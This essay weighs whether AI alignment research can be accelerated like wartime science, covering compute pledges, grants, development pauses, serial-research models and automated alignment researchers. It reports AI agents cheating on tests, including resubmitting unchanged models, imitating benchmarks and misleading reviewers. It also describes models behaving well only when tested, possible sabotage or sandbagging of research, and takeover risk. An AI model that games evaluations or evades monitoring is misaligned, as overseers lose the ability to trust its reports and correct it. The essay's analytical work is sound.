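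The schedule mattered as much as the total. If OpenAI had 100 units of compute in July 2023 and spread 20 of them evenly over four years, the team would have had 10 units after two years. At 1 unit a year for the first three years, it would have had 2 units after two years and received 17 in the fourth year. Researchers can use late compute to run many experiments at once, but they won't have time to plan each experiment around the results of the one before.

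Leike said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. Five sources supported his account and said the shortage worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever joined a failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive and the team lost its most influential advocate. Another source told Kahn that the trouble had been there from the start. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and described an approach based on rigorously testing the models then in development. Kahn reads this as a move away from theoretical work on future models.

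Kahn's sources were anonymous, and several feared losing their jobs or shares. But they agreed on the central point, and OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment. A change of research strategy could explain why managers closed the team, but not why they had refused it compute that OpenAI had publicly pledged. On this evidence, Superalignment was a poor test of whether alignment can be solved in four years, because OpenAI withdrew its support before anyone could find out. In this respect, it resembles the German uranium project more than the search for synthetic penicillin, although OpenAI had at least announced a commitment.

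Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. Singh (2026), in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, puts the company's total reported funding at $8 billion. That is probably more than Hammond's "several billion", but the company intends to build superintelligence as well as make it safe, and outsiders can't easily tell how much of the money pays for safety research.

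Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that safety monitoring was adding about 20 percent to OpenAI's compute costs in August 2026. This monitoring covers existing models, whereas the 20 percent pledged in 2023 was for research on how to align future ones.

### Open grants and active recruitment

The British government chose a more conventional way to fund alignment research, with no deadline for solving the problem. Its AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, companies and charities. By February 2026 the total was £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. In *Our priority research areas*, the institute asks for ways to prevent AI systems that attempt dangerous actions from carrying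 them out, and for ways to design systems that don't attempt them.

The first 60 grants went to people in fields from mathematics to economics. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. A group led by economists at Yale and MIT is studying the incentives and rules around AI systems. Researchers at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. Like OSRD, the project is mobilizing existing experts, though on a far smaller scale.

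The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and funded 60, at most 7.5 percent of all applications. Funding the other 41 at the average grant of about £450,000 would have cost about £18 million, and any further money would have gone to proposals that reviewers had already set aside. The low success rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that many good researchers are waiting for money.

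In February the institute said that applications for another round would open in the summer. By August it said on its page for applicants, *The Alignment Project*, that a similar program was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. Governments can pay much more for research involving AI. In July, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reported over $5 billion of American federal money for the Genesis Mission, which uses AI to speed up science in 278 projects. That is more than a hundred times the Alignment Project's budget.

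The August 2026 essay *Industrializing a small field* argues that an open call for applications is part of the problem. It says funders should decide what research they need and offer leading scientists in neighboring fields money to change direction, as Bush did. It also says they should try to move whole computer science research groups instead of recruiting individuals into small programs. The essay links to a post by Boyd Kane, who says AI safety fellowships turn away more than 95 percent of qualified applicants because there are too few mentors.

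One of the essay's examples is Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell, cryptographers who developed methods for dealing with participants who will cheat only if they are unlikely to be caught. Researchers who study how to verify what AI developers are doing have adopted this idea, but the essay found no public sign that a safety funder had approached either man. A private approach would leave no such sign, and the essay acknowledges that the Alignment Project funds several other cryptographers. Trying the suggestion would still take little effort. Even a few senior recruits could help with the shortage Kane describes, because they can supervise others.

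Much larger sums may soon be available. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their holdings, worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Nobody has reserved this money for AI safety, and charities working on global health and animal welfare also hope for some of it. Many of the company's employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Kumar Garg, whose nonprofit matches donors with scientific projects, warned that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard".

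### Slowing capabilities to gain time

The alternative to speeding up safety research is to give it more time by slowing AI development. In March 2023 an open letter asked for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, a pause the Salon essay called politically infeasible. That July, in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, Shapira preferred a pause to relying on the new Superalignment team. In July 2026 another open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", called for slower progress, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did the same in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier".

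Amodei had concluded that investing in safety was no longer enough. The newsletter Noahpinion quotes him as wanting to slow the development of AI capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". One reason was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own, had attacked the company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. The other was that he thought AI might soon improve itself without human help. He proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between the companies and governments, and international cooperation.

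Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him. Noahpinion takes this as proof of sincerity, since a slowdown would let competitors catch up. Critics replied that regulation could protect established companies from competition, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. Both can be true, because a rule that slows everyone hurts the leaders less than slowing down alone would.

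On 30 November Amodei published a second essay and announced that Anthropic would postpone the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company also moved more than 100 additional employees into alignment, security and related work, about 2 percent of its 5,300 staff if the number was close to 100. Amodei still rejected a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he calls six weeks "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, so investors do not seem to have expected the delay to hurt the company much.

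In six weeks, 100 people can do 600 person-weeks of work, or about eleven and a half person-years. But serial work gains only six weeks. The delay is also small compared with the recent acceleration. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks and then resumed at that speed, the company would make

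2 × 46/52 ≈ 1.8

times as much progress in a year as it did at the old rate.

Amodei's proposed laws would go further. Companies would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model, and the authorities could block models that reached certain capabilities without matching safeguards. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. Anthropic has begun a voluntary 14-day wait. A waiting period gives safety researchers time with each new model before it speeds up the next round of development.

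Altman and Brockman published a different proposal within hours. They suggested common limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. The limits could rise as safety methods improved, but before a model crossed one, its developer would have to show that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI had also suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, as the Greek trade site InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports.

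Such a limit needs a measure of capability. OpenAI favors perplexity, combined with other tests. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p),

where p is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, and a better model would score lower. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories can't easily compare their scores, and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as reasoning in steps. A company could therefore make a model much more capable without changing its score.

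Outside evaluators might catch some of this. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations, including METR and Apollo Research, which will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists source code, training data and unfinished versions of models among the material they may see. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. TheZvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues they fall short of Altman's promise in September to give evaluators the same access as employees.

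All these pauses are voluntary, and Amodei says voluntary action will not be enough. After the November 2026 elections, Wiblin wrote in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes it needs to pass. But President Trump opposes pacing and any binding regulation of AI, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin sees better prospects for narrower measures, such as requiring companies to protect their models from theft before training more powerful ones.

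## Whether AI safety research can be hurried in the same way

A pause gives safety researchers more calendar time, while a crash program gives them more colleagues and equipment. Which would help more depends on how much of their work must be done in sequence. Safety researchers have argued about this since at least 2022, and some have cited wartime science as evidence.

### Known principles and a clear goal

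One argument against a crash program is that AI researchers have less to build on than physicists had in 1942. In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (2019), Martin and Halina point out that the bomb project could draw on about half a century of atomic and nuclear physics, and that its problem was complicated but clear. Nobody understood intelligence that well. Researchers also did not agree on how to recognize general AI, whereas everyone on the bomb project knew after the Trinity test that they had succeeded. Martin and Halina also mention the concentration of experts, the huge budget and the fear of a Nazi bomb.

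They understate how much the wartime staff had to find out, since questions about plutonium-240 and implosion were still largely unsettled in 1942. They were also writing about building AI, not making it safe. Companies have since built far more capable systems without a theory of intelligence, by training larger models and measuring what they can do, so the lack of a theory doesn't always stop an engineering program. That lack matters more for safety if safety is harder to measure than capability.

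Safety researchers also disagree about the goal. Some want an AI system to do the particular task its user intended. Others want it to pursue one person's or organization's interests consistently, and a few want it to agree with correct moral values, which is a far larger job. In an essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a further disagreement about method. Some people think conceptual research, which nobody can yet test by experiment, is basically the only kind that matters, while others think it is basically irrelevant. A sponsor could choose the goal, but choosing a method wouldn't resolve the researchers' disagreement about what would work.

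### A toy model with a 25-year chain

In 2022 Nate Soares, who headed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the theory of alignment, put invented numbers on the problem. Suppose that aligning a general AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 consist of separate five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time. The other 100 form four chains of 25 years each, and nobody can finish a chain faster by adding people. With n researchers, the finishing time is

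T ≥ max(25, 1000/n) years.

Ten people would need 100 years. Forty would need 25 years, with four working on the chains and the other 36 completing five pieces each. Four thousand people would still need 25 years.

Some of Soares's colleagues defended research that advances both alignment and AI capabilities by arguing that it helps alignment more. Soares used the model to argue against them. If general AI is 26 years away and such research brings it two years closer, only 24 years remain, which is too little time to finish the chains even if the research completes all 900 person-years of parallel work. He concluded that most such research does more harm than good.

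The conclusion depends on how long the chains are, which nobody knows. Soares expects long ones because alignment may need new concepts, as he says general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry did. He argues that a new generation sometimes has to grow up with flawed concepts before anyone finds better ones. But Einstein developed general relativity in only about eight years, from 1907 to 1915. If each chain took eight years, 184 people could finish the whole program in that time, with four on the chains and one on each of the 180 pieces.

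Extra people might also shorten a chain if part of it is a wait for a good idea. Suppose 15 of the 25 years are steps of fixed length, and the other ten are the average time one researcher would take to have the idea. If ten equally able people search independently, the average wait falls to one year and the chain to 16. The extra people would not help if they all shared the same mistaken approach, as many people at Los Alamos did with the Super.

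One reader asked whether building general AI has serial chains too. If it does, research that speeds up only the parallel part of AI development would not bring general AI closer, and alignment researchers would have as much time as before. Another reader objected that the model assumes somebody already knows which problems belong to the serial chains, although people may discover this only through the parallel work.

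A third reader argued that engineering is easier to divide among many people than theory, and cited rapid technical progress in wartime as proof. The reply was that alignment had not yet become an engineering problem, but that once someone worked out how to do it in principle, a very large staff could work on the details in parallel. Levin and Maas would say that the field had not reached its runway. This view fits the case of synthetic penicillin well, but not that of implosion.

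Soares also considered the argument that alignment will be easier once researchers have a dangerous AI to study, because more talented people will then join. He accepted that this might add many researcher-years, but not many calendar years. The wartime record gives his opponents some support. Nobody could measure how much plutonium-240 a reactor made until one had made some, and Hanford's xenon problem was negligible at low power. Some steps in alignment may also have to wait for more capable models, in which case stopping AI development completely would stop those steps too.

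### Whether researchers add up

In 2023 Soares made a related claim, that alignment researchers don't seem to "stack". People with different promising approaches can each pursue their own, but they hardly speed one another up, so ten of them make ten separate attempts, each about as fast as one person working alone.

One person with experience in both universities and industry found this unsurprising. He estimated that among competent researchers interested in the same topic, only one pair in 200 to 1,000 think alike enough, and get along well enough, to make each other more productive. Ten researchers form 45 pairs, so on these figures the chance of at least one good match is between 4 and 20 percent. A hundred researchers form 4,950 pairs, which should include about 5 to 25 good matches. If he is right, alignment researchers may fail to make each other more productive partly because there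 are so few of them, and a larger field would help. He also thought research groups undervalued good managers, who can keep people working on the same task.

Others suggested freeing the best theorists from chores, or giving them expert tutors to help them learn new mathematics faster. These measures would slightly speed up work that has to be done in sequence, but would not allow it to be split among more people. A bolder suggestion was to set up a hundred or a thousand small teams, each with a mathematician, a programmer, a machine learning theorist and a manager, and expect perhaps 1 percent to succeed. If the teams succeed or fail independently, a hundred of them have a 63 percent chance of at least one success, and a thousand are almost certain to have one.

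But someone would have to recognize the successful teams. With a thousand teams, about ten would succeed and 990 would fail. If reviewers mistakenly approved 5 percent of the failures, they would accept about 50 false solutions along with the ten real ones. Success was easier to recognize in the implosion work at Los Alamos, because the staff could see whether a piece of metal had collapsed evenly.

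### The case for ordinary science

Some researchers think alignment is less unusual than Soares does. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, doubted that safety work is especially serial. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, argued in 2023 that alignment is a machine learning problem, so researchers can study it with ordinary experiments. He wrote that they should think of methods that might still work when people can no longer judge an AI's answers, then test those methods on existing models. He was enthusiastic about a recent attempt to detect, without human ratings, whether a model was being honest.

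Aschenbrenner cited an estimate of about 300 full-time alignment researchers at the time, and thought 100,000 people might be working on AI. He therefore took the slow progress as almost no evidence that alignment was too hard, and called for a billion-dollar effort on the scale of Operation Warp Speed. He was right that a small effort is a poor test, but it is equally poor evidence that a large effort would succeed. OSRD's leaders were just as confident about synthetic penicillin. Aschenbrenner also expected that the companies' favored plan, using weaker AI systems to help align stronger ones, would leave nobody quite sure whether the result was safe.

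Several researchers have since become much more optimistic. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He thinks developers can fail many times and learn from it, because new models are expensive and improve too gradually for any one to gain a decisive advantage. David Dalrymple, a program director at a British research agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent. Jan Leike, now at Anthropic, says developers can improve their safeguards step by step as their models improve.

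If they are right, alignment resembles penicillin fermentation, where workers measured each batch and improved the next. But this approach works only if people notice and survive the failures, and have enough time between models to correct mistakes. Anthropic's recent acceleration makes that time less certain.

A crash program could also pursue many independent approaches at once. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, which works on a theoretical backup in case current methods fail completely. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, he puts its chance of success closer to 10 percent than to 50. Ten independent approaches with a 10 percent chance each would have a 65 percent chance of at least one success. But approaches that all depend on people recognizing bad behavior are not independent and may fail together. A theoretical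 backup is valuable, as fermentation was, because it doesn't rely on the step where the other approaches might fail.

### Work that teams can divide

People who argue about whether "alignment" has to be done one step after another treat very different jobs as one. The table, whose entries are judgments, divides AI safety research by how people can check the results.

| Kind of work | How researchers can check it | What more staff could do |
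| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluations of known failures | Compare models that have a failure with models that don't | Cover more failures at once |
| Monitoring of AI agents | Count how much planted misbehavior the monitor catches | Try more attacks and more monitors |
| Interpretability tools | See whether the tool finds a flaw that researchers planted | Study more models, and more parts of each |
| Alignment theory | Mostly by argument, until a theory makes a testable prediction | Pursue more approaches independently |
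| Assurance that a new model is safe to use | No agreed test before use | Gather more evidence, though it may share the same errors |

Soares himself said the clearest case of parallel work is studying the behavior and inner workings of AI systems. Researchers also build "model organisms", which are models or small test settings built to show a particular kind of misalignment, much as biologists use fruit flies. One team can create the misaligned model while another tries to detect or correct the problem. These projects have clear tasks and produce results quickly, so more money and staff could probably speed them up.

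Assurance is harder because it has to cover behavior that nobody has seen. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) defines an overall safety assessment as an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming, meaning strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Researchers can't safely test for this by giving a model the chance to do serious harm. They have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and probes of the model's inner workings, and judge how much these reveal.

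They must also combine evidence whose errors may be related. Suppose five tests each have a 20 percent chance of missing a scheming model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is

0.2⁵ = 0.00032,

or about 1 in 3,000. Now suppose there is also a 10 percent chance that the tests share a false assumption, such as that the model can't tell when someone is testing it, and that all five fail if it is false. The chance that all of them miss the scheming model is then slightly over 10 percent, about 300 times as high. A sixth test based on the same assumption would hardly reduce it. A large staff could therefore produce far more evidence with almost no gain in safety.

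### Failures that appear late

As with the tolerance dose for radiation, early results may look reassuring only because the harm has not appeared yet. An AI system might pass every test and misbehave only when it has more power or detects no monitoring.

More testing helps if the tests resemble real use. If a model behaves well in 1,000 such tests, its true rate of bad behavior is probably below 0.3 percent. But a model, unlike a tumor, can respond to being studied. If it behaves well whenever it recognizes a test, a million clean results may be no evidence of how it behaves otherwise.

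Waiting may also teach researchers less about AI than it did about radiation. Radiation cancers follow a rough biological timetable, so doctors who keep following exposed workers eventually learn the risk. An AI's misbehavior may instead depend on opportunity, in which case years of experience with a weaker model might never reveal it. Health physicists could also lower the dose limit several times as evidence arrived. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI developers may not get this chance, because a single overconfident assessment could lead them to release a catastrophically misaligned model.

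AI researchers have one advantage over the doctors because they can deliberately create a defective model and study it within days, without injuring a patient. Such models are their best substitute for the dial painters, although nobody knows how closely a planted defect resembles one that arises naturally.

### Automated researchers with a score to improve

Wartime managers could hire more people, but they could not make one physicist think ten times as fast. AI researchers might do the equivalent, which would shorten serial work as well as parallel work. Suppose one of Soares's 25-year chains consists of 20 years of thinking and 5 years of waiting for experiments. A researcher who thinks ten times as fast would finish it in

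20/10 + 5 = 7 years.

Even infinitely fast thinking would leave the 5 years of experiments.

In August Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, reported the best evidence so far that AI can do useful alignment research. They chose ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, such as deception, flattering agreement with a user's false beliefs, and leaking private information. Five AI agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure. An agent proposed a training method, applied it to a small model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

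(new result − original result) / (perfect result − original result).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares across several benchmarks. If a method achieved 60 percent of the possible improvement on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average would be 40 percent but the geometric mean would be zero. An agent therefore could not succeed by doing well on only some of the benchmarks.

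For each of the ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing kept their benefits on models up to 4.7 times the size of the originals. A separate experiment provided a small example of a weaker AI helping to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 and raised that version's score on a simulated audit to 65 percent. The released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent.

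Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop each one. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method did better on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents also tried more methods, which made a high best score more likely by chance. If all methods were equally good and their scores varied only by chance, following a bell curve, the best of the agents' roughly 150 methods would typically score 2.6 standard deviations above average, compared with one for the best of four, which is about the number of human ideas per failure.

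The result is therefore better evidence that the agents can make many attempts cheaply than that they have superior insight, but that is still useful. At $4 an hour for each agent, five agents cost about $960 for 48 hours, excluding the cost of the computers that trained the models. Eight hours of one person's work cost $1,200. Implosion research also advanced by informed trial and error, though results took days or weeks instead of half an hour.

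This speed depends on short experiments. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures may appear only when an AI works on a task for days. In the main study, each agent tried about 30 methods for a given failure. If each test took three days, 30 of them would take three months. Alignment might then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

Monitoring caught the agents cheating on 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4 percent. In most cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. In others, it imitated the benchmark or tried to mislead the reviewer. None of the methods that the study reported came from cheating. But Opus 4.8 also confirmed the suspected cases, so any kind of cheating that the model tends to overlook would be missing from the count.

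### Automated researchers without a score

A second study from the same summer gave AI agents questions with no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished conference papers and gave each to an agent running on Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and extra computing power for experiments, but could not see the original paper. The researchers who had written that paper then graded the agent's work.

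They rejected both results, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments and repairs to their own computing setup. They failed mainly at deciding what to investigate and when to change course. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both dropped ambitious ideas after small, weak tests and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When their own automated reviewer rejected draft after draft, they added caveats instead of redesigning the research.

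Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had done the work. But a second run of one question, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had nearly all the same problems. One of the two questions, from the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them, which is close to alignment. Opus 4.8 did well when it had a score to improve but badly when it had to judge its own progress. The two studies used different standards, but they suggest that automation will speed up the measurable parts of safety research first.

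Carlsmith reached a similar view by sorting research according to how people evaluate it. He is most hopeful about alignment work that experiments or formal proofs can check. He argues that developers could automate that work first, then use it to find better ways of checking conceptual work. The easier part of the field would then help with the harder part, much as the reactors at Oak Ridge and Hanford supplied the samples and material that Los Alamos needed.

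Carlsmith also lists ways the plan could fail. A scheming AI might sabotage its research or deliberately underperform. Even without a hidden aim, an AI might produce whatever pleases its evaluators, and there are few examples of excellent alignment research to train it on. Developers might also give the work too little computing power, staff or time, as OpenAI did with its Superalignment team. He therefore still considers restraint on AI capabilities extremely important.

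Bowkis and colleagues stress that AIs doing research can be dangerous even when they are not scheming. Training rewards work that human reviewers approve, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Many copies of one model may also make the same mistake, so a thousand copies may add little more independent judgment than one, unlike a thousand human chemists, who had different teachers and habits.

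### Christiano's warning in November 2026

Christiano, now on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave three public lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November. In the version he published with Wiblin, he says there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. In such a takeover, AI systems would pursue their own goals and people could no longer stop them. He describes current fixes as "promising but partial". For example, when developers penalize cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. In October, he had told reporters that training on human ratings would probably break down at some point, and that people would soon need AI systems to review other AI systems.

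He stressed that any probability he gave was a subjective opinion. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three. In the lectures he compared the odds of a takeover to a coin flip, but only if companies built AI as fast as they could, which he does not expect.

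Part of Christiano's alarm came from mathematics, where he said AI had made more progress in October than in the previous decade. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) quotes him asking what would happen if machine learning advanced in the same way. He acknowledged that machine learning is messier and depends more on computing power. Mathematicians can also check a proof without waiting for real-world results, so a similar surge would probably help capability research, which has clear scores, more than assurance. Christiano raised his estimate of the chance of sustained acceleration from 50 percent to about two-thirds, though he had little confidence in the data. He said three METR researchers had reached a similar conclusion after studying Anthropic's private data for weeks, but could not publish the results.

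Geoffrey Irving, one of Bowkis's co-authors, thinks superintelligence could arrive within two to three years. In a June interview summarized by Tom Reed (2026), he says the companies' alignment plans might work, but nobody has compelling evidence that they will still work as AI passes human level. If he and Christiano are right about the timing, even the seven-year chain in the example above would take more than twice the time available. Christiano thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance to stop later if they need to.
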